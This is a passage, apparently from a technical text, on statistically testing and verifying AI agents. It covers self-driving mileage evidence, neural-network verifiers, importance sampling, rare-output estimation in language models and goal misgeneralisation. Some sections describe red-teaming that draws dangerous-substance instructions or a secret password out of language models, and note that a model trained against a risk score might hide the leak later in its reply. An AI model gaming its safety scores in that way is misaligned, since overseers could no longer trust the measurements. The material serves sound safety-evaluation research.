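Before road testing, an assessor states only how likely the car is to meet an engineering goal, such as causing a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. The method then assumes the worst about everything else, namely that a car meeting the goal only just meets it, and that a car missing it has a death rate just above p, the level the assessor wants to exclude.

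Let ε be the rate set as the goal. A record of n miles without a death multiplies the odds that the car meets the goal by about e^((p − ε)n). To be 95 per cent confident, an assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident has odds of 9 to 1, so the record has to multiply them by only 2.1. One who starts out 10 per cent confident has odds of 1 to 9, so the record has to multiply them by 171. For a death rate no higher than that of human drivers, the first assessor needs 69 million miles and the second needs 476 million, compared with RAND's 275 million.

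Suppose the goal for the cart is at most one fall in 100,000 runs. A tester who is initially 90 per cent confident that the policy meets this goal needs about 755 runs without a fall to rule out a rate above one in 1,000, while one who is initially 10 per cent confident needs about 5,190. Without taking initial confidence into account, the test takes 2,995 runs.

The saving depends on a clean record. In an example with 43 deaths, the classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, while the cautious method requires 79 billion even with 90 per cent initial confidence. Clean driving also cannot support a claim stricter than the original goal, however many miles are driven, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the stricter claim.

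To justify 90 per cent confidence beforehand, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem that does not rely on machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They think no one has yet solved how to justify enough confidence for the reliability now wanted from self-driving cars.

### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. The project later became Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 it estimates for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about 3 over the whole distance instead of 58.

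For injuries, this mileage exceeds the 161 million miles that RAND thought necessary to detect a 20 per cent improvement, and the difference is far larger than 20 per cent. The number of miles is therefore no longer a good reason to doubt the injury result, although the comparison can still be wrong in other ways. For example, human drivers fail to report many minor crashes, so Waymo adjusts its benchmark for injury crashes using an estimate of how many go unreported. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

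At the national death rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if self-driving cars caused none over that distance, it would not be quite enough to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'.

An excellent average is also weak evidence of safety in conditions that make up few of the miles. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, a failure that no crash statistic records, as the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California barred the company from state freeways six days later.

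*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, and that another Waymo car had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo stressed that there was no collision or injury in the construction closure. It then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. If the safety property is "the car never enters a closed road", these were violations, but they don't change the injury figures.

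Nearly all of this evidence also came after deployment. Waymo's cars drove the 271 million miles without a human driver in their actual areas of operation, so the public was exposed to the risk while the company measured it. Kalra and Paddock had warned that it might be impossible to establish the safety of self-driving cars before the public could use them, and suggested pilot studies before widespread use.

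Software updates weaken the evidence further. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that p stays the same, but developers keep changing the software, often in response to what they learned from recent miles. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free miles therefore restarts with each version. Most changes are probably improvements, but as Zhao and colleagues observe, one update could raise the failure rate sharply, and a forecast based on the earlier trend would not reflect this until the next failure.

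Reinforcement learning is only one of several techniques in Waymo's system. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes several large models, detailed maps, and a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's driving record is therefore good evidence about a learned driver combined with an independent check, but much weaker evidence about what a policy trained on reward would do alone.

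Waymo also reports tens of billions of miles in simulation, more than RAND's 8.8 billion. Simulation makes large samples practical, and engineers can repeat the tests after each update. But these tests measure the failure rate only in the simulator. If every simulated construction closure has neat rows of cones, running more miles doesn't test the policy on closures marked differently.

### What a neural-network verifier does

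A proof could cover every input without listing them. Corsi and colleagues describe a neural-network verifier as taking a network, a condition on its inputs, and a condition that describes unwanted outputs. The verifier looks for an input that meets the first condition and produces an output that meets the second. If it finds one, the designer has a concrete example of the failure. If it proves that none exists, the network never produces an unwanted output for any input that meets the first condition, including the infinitely many between test points.

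For example, suppose a tiny network steers the cart back to the centre of its lane. The input x is the cart's distance from the centre, between −1 and 1 metre, with negative values to the left. Two internal units compute

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x),

and the strength of the steering correction is h₁ + h₂ degrees. The designer wants a proof that the correction never exceeds 1.5 degrees, because a sharper turn could tip the cart over.

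The verifier first finds that each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the correction is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it allows for both units to reach 1 at once, which no x can cause. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, h₂ is 0 and the correction is at most 1. If x is at most 0, h₁ is 0 and the correction is again at most 1. These cases cover every x, so the proof is complete.

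Real verifiers use the same method, called branch and bound, with more accurate bounds. Most networks they handle consist largely of units of this type, known as ReLUs, which pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. Once we know which units are at zero, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. But each unit has two settings, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, and a verifier succeeds only if its bounds let it discard almost all of them in large groups.

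### Why the general problem is hard

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying such networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. Verification is in NP because running the network on a proposed counterexample shows whether it is one. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

The proof shows how to turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false makes a whole list of statements of the form "A or B or C" true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula

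1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

then gives 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is, and one ReLU can compute it. "Not A" is simply 1 − a. The network adds up the results for all the statements, and the total equals the number of statements only if every one of them is true. Some extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that can always determine whether the total reaches that number can therefore solve any such puzzle.

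No known method solves every NP-complete problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and finding one would prove that P equals NP. But the theorem is about the hardest cases, so the network in a particular cart may still be easy to verify, and a verifier may not have to go through all 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Experiments are needed to find out how far verification can go in practice.

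### What recent verifiers can handle

The best current evidence comes from an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), proving the requirement in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple program entered for comparison settled 46 per cent. The runner-up settled 3,108 problems, and its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

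The networks vary enormously in size, and so do the questions about them:

| Network | What the verifier checks | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | The label stays the same when some or all pixels change slightly | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |
| Image generator with a distance estimator | The estimated distance matches the requested one | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
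| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | The advice obeys stated rules | 13,000 | 5 |
| Certificates for control systems | Conditions that imply safe control hold | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Quadrotor controller | The drone remains stable | 275 | 6 |

The success rate applies to the chosen problems, not to networks in general. Contestants propose many of the problems and vote on which ones count. Some of the networks were trained in ways that make them easier to verify. One benchmark uses vision transformers with only two or three layers because larger ones are hard to handle, and these small networks recognised only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Corsi and colleagues note that it is unclear how to verify large language models at all.

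The largest networks also have to meet only a modest requirement, that small changes to one particular photograph do not alter the label. The requirement cannot be that the network recognises every pedestrian, because nobody can write down a mathematical condition that picks out exactly the images with a pedestrian in them.

The image generator in the table is a way around this. It is a network that draws a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, with four other inputs that vary the surroundings. The designers connected it to a second network that estimates the distance, and the verifier checks the pair as a single network with five inputs. The proof then covers infinitely many pictures, but only ones the generator can draw, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a vehicle that looks different from all of them.

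Verifiers are programs too, and they contain bugs. In one competition, the winning verifier gave one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported, and the fourth-placed verifier gave 94. Rounding also causes errors, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while a computer runs the network with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring every "safe" verdict to come with a proof that other software can check.

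Even so, an engineer can rerun the verifier in hours after a software update, whereas collecting enough failure-free road miles again takes years.

### One decision and many

Most of these proofs show that the network's next output is acceptable for any input of a certain kind. A claim like "the cart never falls" covers whole runs. Each action changes the next input, so proving such a claim requires analyzing the network and its environment together.

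One approach is to copy the network once for each step and connect the copies with a description of how the cart moves. For 100 steps, a network with 300 ReLUs becomes one with 30,000, and the proof would cover only those steps. The bounds also get looser, because each step's range of possible outputs determines the next step's range of inputs. If each step made the range 5 per cent too wide, after 100 steps it would be about 130 times as wide as it should be.

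A better approach, where it works, is to find a set of states that the agent can never leave. The set must contain every starting state and no bad state, and from any state in the set, the agent's next action must lead to another state in the set. If so, the agent stays safe forever, even though the verifier has checked only one step from each state. For the cart, the set could be all states in which it is further from the ledge than its stopping distance. The policy passes if it always brakes or turns early enough to keep the cart in that set.

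The hard part is finding a suitable set for a complicated agent. In the quadrotor benchmark, a second trained function defines the set. It assigns a number to each state, and the set contains the states whose number is below a chosen level. The number has to fall at every step, so a drone that starts in the set stays in it. The verifier checks this for a controller with very few parameters, using a small neural network that approximates the equations of the drone's physics. The proof holds for the approximation, so any difference from the real drone needs a separate argument.

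No general method can check every requirement that spans many steps. Kim and colleagues consider rules such as "do not return to this area within a given number of steps" for robots with continuous positions and speeds. Enforcing such a rule requires knowing whether a safe action will always be available. They note that this question is typically undecidable, meaning that no procedure is guaranteed to finish with an answer in every case. In their setting, it becomes decidable when the robot's movements involve no chance and the relevant part of its next state follows from the present state and action. Many robots come close to meeting these conditions, but not when they work in a warehouse full of people.

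Corsi and colleagues analysed hundreds of trained networks with nearly perfect test results and found none that was safe on every input. Some of the unsafe inputs may never occur in practice, because a verifier considers every input its condition allows, including those the agent can't reach. But the designer can't assume this, and a counterexample doesn't show what the agent should do instead. When a proof fails, the designer can retrain the network and try the proof again, restrict the agent to the situations for which the proof succeeded, or leave the network unverified and check its actions against a much smaller model of the environment.

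## Can targeted tests find the rare failures that random tests miss?

In random testing, nearly all runs cover situations that the agent handles easily. A tester who has some idea which situations are dangerous can test those more often. These tests will produce a higher failure rate than ordinary use would, so the tester has to correct the result to get the rate in ordinary use.

### Importance sampling

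The standard correction is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary use, and q(x) the probability that the tester chooses it. Each run has an outcome c, which is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. From n runs, the tester estimates the failure probability as

(1/n) Σ cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Each run is weighted by the ratio p/q. If the tester chooses a situation 50 times as often as it occurs, each failure in that situation counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

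Suppose the ledge is wet on 1 per cent of the delivery cart's runs, and the cart falls on one wet run in ten but never on a dry one. The ledge route then has the same failure probability as before, 0.001. A random test of 1,000 runs contains, on average, ten wet runs and one fall, but more than a third of such tests contain no fall.

Now the tester wets the ledge on half of the runs. About 50 of the 500 wet runs end in a fall. Each fall has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.001. Its typical error is about 14 per cent of the true value, compared with 100 per cent for a random test of the same length. Random testing would need about 53,000 runs to be as precise.

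The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repeated tests. Situation x comes up with probability q(x) and each of its failures has weight p(x)/q(x), so q cancels and each situation contributes in proportion to p(x). The estimate stays unbiased for any q that is above zero wherever a failure can happen, though a badly chosen q makes it noisier.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose the cart falls on one wet run in 20, which accounts for only half of its falls. The other half happen when low sun dazzles its camera. This occurs on one run in 1,000, always when the ledge is dry, and the cart falls on half of those runs. The true probability of a fall is still 0.001, but a tester who knows only about the water and tests only wet runs will get 0.0005, however long the test.

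A tester who leaves half of the runs dry meets the condition for an unbiased estimate. But in 78 per cent of tests of 1,000 runs, the sun causes no fall, and the estimate is again about 0.0005. In the rest, each fall caused by the sun adds about 0.002, so the estimate is 0.0025 or more. The average over many tests is correct, but a tester who runs only one test will probably report half the true risk. That tester would see no sign of the error, because the results would contain about 25 falls, all with the same small weight.

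### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The tester therefore needs to know where failures are likely, which is hard to learn from an agent that almost never fails. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows that this is easier to learn from the agent's own training. Early versions of an agent fail often, and the training process can record each failure along with the run's starting conditions.

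They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting conditions x and the stage of training. To find a failure in the finished agent, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

They tried the method on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall was a failure. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose. These are the medians over five agents for finding a first failure, and the number of runs needed to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95 per cent reliability:

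| | Random testing | Targeted testing |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Runs to find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the risk, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Runs to estimate the risk, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

On average, random testing took 77 hours to find a failure in the humanoid agent, while targeted testing took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Estimating the agent's risk with random testing took more runs than the roughly 300,000 the agent had needed to learn the task.

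Targeted testing saves many more runs in finding a failure than in estimating the risk, because a search can concentrate on the most dangerous known situation, whereas an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. To estimate the risk, Uesato and colleagues drew situations at random and accepted each for testing with probability √f(x). They proved that this gives the smallest possible error if f is exactly right. In the example with two causes of falls, a tester who knew f would make 76 per cent of the runs wet and 24 per cent sunny, and the typical error after 1,000 runs would be about 9 per cent.

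The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in its training. After 500,000 runs of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the test could not rank them. The targeted test soon exposed the weak ones, and the researchers used it to choose a version that was more than three times as reliable.

A simpler method replays the starting conditions that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, far fewer than random testing. But it found no failures for one of the five agents, even though that agent could still fail. An agent can learn to handle the cases it failed on and still have the underlying weakness.

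The predictor has a similar limitation. Uesato and colleagues state that their method assumes weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. The predictor must correctly identify which situations are riskier than others, but it need not get the overall level of risk right, because multiplying every prediction by the same number changes neither the search nor the estimate. Suppose early versions of the cart ignored the camera and slid off wet ledges, while the final version relies on the camera to slow down near water. The training records would then contain thousands of falls on wet ledges and none caused by the sun.

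If the predictor underrates some failures, a short test will often underestimate the risk. Uesato and colleagues reduced this danger by giving unfamiliar situations a higher predicted risk. They also suggested running a random test alongside the targeted one, which at most doubles the amount of testing. In their two tasks the method covered the important failures, since its estimates agreed with reference values from 5 million random runs in driving and 20 million for the humanoid. But they could check this only because they could simulate millions of runs, and a tester who could run a real system that many times would have little need for the method.

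### Simulated traffic

On a road, much of the danger comes from what other drivers do, so a tester needs a model of how they behave. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues built one from videos of traffic on a Californian motorway for their 2018 paper, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They placed a self-driving car among five simulated vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch and estimated how often it would come dangerously close to a collision.

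The driving study had no records from weaker agents, but it had a graded measure of danger, the shortest time to collision during a run. This allowed it to use the cross-entropy method, which improves the sampler in rounds. Each round simulates a batch of runs, selects the most dangerous few per cent, and shifts the sampling probabilities towards the conditions that produced them. The resulting sampler favoured conditions in which the car was boxed in and the vehicles behind it were about 20 per cent faster. A score that records only failure or success would not work here, because the early rounds would usually contain no failures to learn from.

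The sampler produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random simulation, but its estimates were sometimes only modestly more precise. For one of the rarest events, 100,000 targeted runs gave an estimated rate of 19.8 ± 8.9 per million, and the same number of random runs gave 20 ± 14.1. A longer random test of 1.3 million runs gave 12.4 ± 3.1.

The estimate also depends on the traffic model. O'Kelly and colleagues write that the probability is meaningful only to the extent that testers can estimate how other drivers behave. Similarly, if the cart's tester believes that the ledge is wet on 1 per cent of runs and the real figure is 3 per cent, the estimated risk from water will be a third of the true risk, and further testing will not correct the error. A poor traffic model can still help testers find dangerous manoeuvres, which are worth fixing even if nobody knows how often they occur.

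Researchers at the University of Michigan trained virtual drivers to be dangerous. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes how a real car drove on a test track while reacting to this virtual traffic. The researchers removed the long uneventful stretches from the driving data, so the virtual drivers trained only on the moments that mattered for safety. According to the university, this cut the necessary test miles by 99.99 per cent.

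*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's current method. For each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make, the software multiplies the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability that it would then cause a crash. It adds these products for each vehicle, picks the vehicle with the highest total and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the others drive normally. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q over all its steps, where p is the probability of the chosen manoeuvre in normal driving and q is its probability in the test. To make the traffic realistic, the group also let simulated drivers occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle, and adjusted how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics.

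Liu and colleagues treat the car under test as a black box, so they calculate the probability of a crash as if a typical human driver were in its place. This is a weakness if the car fails where people do not. The calculation gives such moments a low crash probability, so they come up no more often in the test than in ordinary traffic, as with the dazzling sun in the cart's test. They cite a study in which over 90 per cent of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

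Partly for this reason, there is a separate test of basic skills, such as reacting to another car cutting in. A car that passes every sampled case earns a certificate with a stated level of confidence. That confidence depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, which the test itself should ideally establish.

The group applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the system showed 6 of 14 basic skills and crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025) had earlier estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for the same system. Both figures clearly show that the system was not ready for public roads. They are weaker evidence that the method can measure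 very rare failures, because a car that crashes about every 330 miles would soon crash in ordinary simulated traffic too.

### Searching without estimating a rate

A tester who only wants to find failures can drop the weights and search in any way that works. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for failures in the planning software of a commercial self-driving lorry. In their simulation, a car cut in front of the lorry, and they added errors to the lorry's measurement of the car's position. Two thousand runs with random errors produced no collision. By the usual calculation, this rules out only collision rates above about 0.15 per cent.

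They then compared two targeted methods. The first trained a reinforcement learning agent as an adversary, rewarding it for choosing likely errors that led to a collision. After 1,000 training runs, it caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 test runs. The second trained a generative model in stages on the most dangerous errors found so far, and it caused a collision in only 3.1 per cent of runs.

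However, the generative model found more varied errors than the adversary, which tended to repeat a single pattern, and its errors were much more likely to occur. A high failure rate in a targeted test can therefore mean that the search keeps finding the same weakness. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the lorry would crash. Warner and colleagues also assumed larger sensor errors than a sensor within specification should produce, and four of the generative model's nine collisions were physically unavoidable.

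*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes STARLA, a tool that tests agents using a genetic algorithm. STARLA starts from recorded runs and trains a classifier to predict which runs contain a fault. It then creates new candidate runs by joining the start of one run to the end of another at a point where the agent treats the two situations as equivalent. It also slightly changes some situations, for example by altering the speed, to imitate imprecise sensors. After ten generations, it replays the most promising candidates to check that the agent actually behaves that way and fails.

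With equal numbers of executed runs, STARLA found an average of 2,367 faulty runs in a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, while random testing found 1,789. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, STARLA found 466 and random testing found 390. The advantage shrank when STARLA's budget included the random runs it needs at the start. The experiment shows that the search can find more faulty runs than random testing, but these agents failed often, in about 33 and 13 per cent of random runs, so it provides little evidence about failures that occur once in 100,000 runs.

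### Rare outputs of language models

A language model can give many different answers to the same prompt, because it chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. With a billion users, even an answer that occurs once in a billion attempts would appear regularly. Several papers from 2026 use importance sampling to estimate how likely such rare answers are.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, take a copy of the model and change its weights (the numbers inside the network) so that it produces the unwanted output more often. They then sample answers from the copy and adjust for how likely the original model was to give each one. They tested the method on more than 300 rare outputs from two small models, GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For one family of outputs, with probabilities between one in ten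 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the training of the copy. For outputs rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples from GPT-2 were typically enough to estimate the probability to within a factor of about 16 in 95 per cent of repeated tests.

An answer's correction is the product of the corrections for its tokens, so small mismatches compound quickly. If the copy is half as likely as the original to choose each of ten tokens, the answer needs a correction of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Such an answer will rarely appear in the sample, but it should count heavily when it does.

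The copy also learns from a scoring function that the researchers supply, and it may miss any way of failing that this function scores low. Yang and colleagues note that a sample can look stable while missing an important way of failing, and that the corrections they observe cannot guarantee that the sample covers the ways they have not seen. They could measure their errors because they had chosen events whose probability they could establish independently, which is much harder to do for an event such as an agent deleting a company's database.

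Another method, from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), steers the model's internal activity towards harmful answers. Stronger steering produces more of them but can make the altered model less like the original. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) draws every answer from the original model instead of a separate sampler, and regularly shifts effort to the half-finished answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event.

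Testers can also search for prompts instead of answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that importance sampling over prompts often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest outputs. The method then estimates the probability of those outputs as zero, which is too low.

### Forecasting from near misses

Importance sampling works by causing failures, which may be dangerous if the agent acts in the real world. Forecasting avoids this by extrapolating from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with the probability that a given prompt leads to an unwanted answer. Most prompts in a test may never produce one, but some come closer than others. The paper uses the riskiest prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce an unwanted answer.

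They convert each probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p). For the highest scores, they found that the share S of prompts scoring above ψ roughly follows

log S = aψ + b.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. This is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the line, it shrinks by a third again for every further tenfold increase:

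| Number of prompts | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.002 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.017 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 (forecast) |

In this example, a developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no failure, but could predict that at least one of a million users will send a prompt that causes a failure about one time in 15.

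Small risks add up across prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing an unwanted answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the riskiest prompt.

The main experiment tested whether four Anthropic models would reveal how to make 19 dangerous substances. The method used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability that the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit this information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and it was too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 per cent of the time.

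The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the remaining 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. So the method is usually informative but sometimes badly wrong, and a developer can't tell which from the forecast alone. Jones and colleagues only tested deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, and assumed that both contain the same kinds of prompt.

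### When the forecast is too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies three sources of error in the forecast. The ten highest scores vary by chance from one test to another, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The scores may also not follow a straight line, which can push the forecast either way. The most serious error for safety occurs when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast can be far too low.

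They tested this on real prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that were labeled as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with a large error, the forecast based on 250 prompts was too low for another 2,050 by a factor of about 60.

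A better forecasting method might not help, because the common inputs may contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, use the test set to forecast the highest risks in the deployment, and train the model to make that forecast more accurate.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. Training without a safeguard and always with the same split improved the forecast, but raised the highest probability of a failure from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Using only the training signals that would lower a risk prevented this.

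In the first experiment, users tried to make a language model reveal a secret password. Prompts designed by an optimisation program made up 0.32 per cent of the total, so a test of 44 prompts had an 87 per cent chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 had a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which means the typical error shrank by a factor of roughly 8. In the second experiment, an agent moved through grid layouts, a few of which contained many traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, and the typical error by a factor of roughly 4.

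In the grid, ordinary training to maximise the return improved the forecast by a factor of 15, as much as the new method did. The new method did better only after the researchers applied a simple correction to both forecasts, when it achieved a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved 33 of 40 forecasts. So far, the large gains come from tasks that the researchers built to contain a rare hazard.

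The method also needs the rare hazards in its training data. It can teach a model to behave predictably on known kinds of password attack, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new examples of the kinds used in training. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, for example if the model learns to reveal the password later in its reply, in text the score does not cover. To test for this, they checked 8,064 longer replies from each of their models with 4 billion parameters. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies, and the trained model in none.

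### When a targeted test finds nothing

Suppose the tester runs the cart 1,000 times on a wet ledge and it never falls. The tester can then be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a fall on a wet run is at most 0.3 per cent. If the ledge is wet on 1 per cent of all runs, the chance that water causes a fall on any given run is at most 3 in 100,000. Random testing would need about 100,000 runs without a fall to establish the same limit. However, the targeted result covers only falls caused by water, and it depends on the 1 per cent figure being accurate.

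A search that finds no failures supports even less, because it may have missed the places where failures occur. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, estimating how often failures occur, and proving that none can. A search such as STARLA is used for the first aim, and importance sampling for the second. The paper's estimates take the model of the environment as given, so by definition they cover only failures within that model. Forecasting also estimates a probability, but it further assumes that the highest risks follow the extrapolated line.

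None of these methods achieves the third aim. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) therefore pairs STARLA with a second tool that monitors the agent as it runs and tries to predict violations before they happen.

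## Does good behaviour in training and tests carry over to new situations?

A targeted test, like a random one, shows only how an agent behaves in the situations the tester creates. Training has the same limitation, which follows from the formula for expected return:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a).

If a policy never reaches state s, the visit count F(s, a) is zero for every action there, so what the policy would do in s has no effect on J. Two policies can therefore have the same J and behave in opposite ways in s. There are usually many such policies. For example, if training misses 100 states that each offer two actions, 2¹⁰⁰ policies (about 10³⁰) behave identically in the states training reaches, and they all have the same J.

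Suppose two delivery carts have learned to take the floor route. One does so by avoiding the ledge, and the other by following a yellow line that has always run along the route, well away from the ledge. Both score 9 on every run and neither ever falls. Then warehouse staff rearrange the corridor, and the line now runs along the ledge. The cart that avoids the ledge stays on the floor, but the one that follows the line falls about once in 1,000 runs. With C = 2,000, that cart's average reward drops from 9 to 7.99.

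A million runs without a fall in the old corridor would not have revealed the difference. They would show that the second cart falls less than about three times in a million runs, but only in that corridor. A larger penalty for falling wouldn't have helped either, since the cart never fell in training.

The second cart's behaviour in the new corridor depends on how its neural network extends what it learned in the old one. Networks often do this sensibly, or they would be useless outside the exact situations they trained on. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often they go wrong, and how badly.

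### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested a case much like the second cart in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often leaving the coin behind.

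In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong aim. This can be more dangerous than incompetence, since a cart that stops in an unfamiliar corridor does less damage than one that drives along a ledge.

This failure differs from reward hacking because the reward function was correct and would have rewarded the coin in its new place too. The training levels contained no case in which the two aims led to different actions. The obvious remedy is to move the coin around during training, which gives such cases a positive visit count and makes J differ between the two aims. But the designer has to notice the ambiguity first, which is hard in a warehouse, where many things always occur together.

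### Opponents that look for the gap

A Go program that trains by playing against itself seems less prone to this problem because it meets an enormous variety of positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human player, while leaving KataGo's network unchanged.

The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it did not play Go well by ordinary standards. It drew KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then surrounded and captured the ring because KataGo did not respond in time. The same strategy worked against other strong programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

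Competent players rarely form such rings, so KataGo's games against itself probably included very few of them. Its results against ordinary opponents did not reveal the weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024): training the program on hand-made positions of this type, training attacker and defender in turn over many rounds, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none withstood an opponent newly trained against the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

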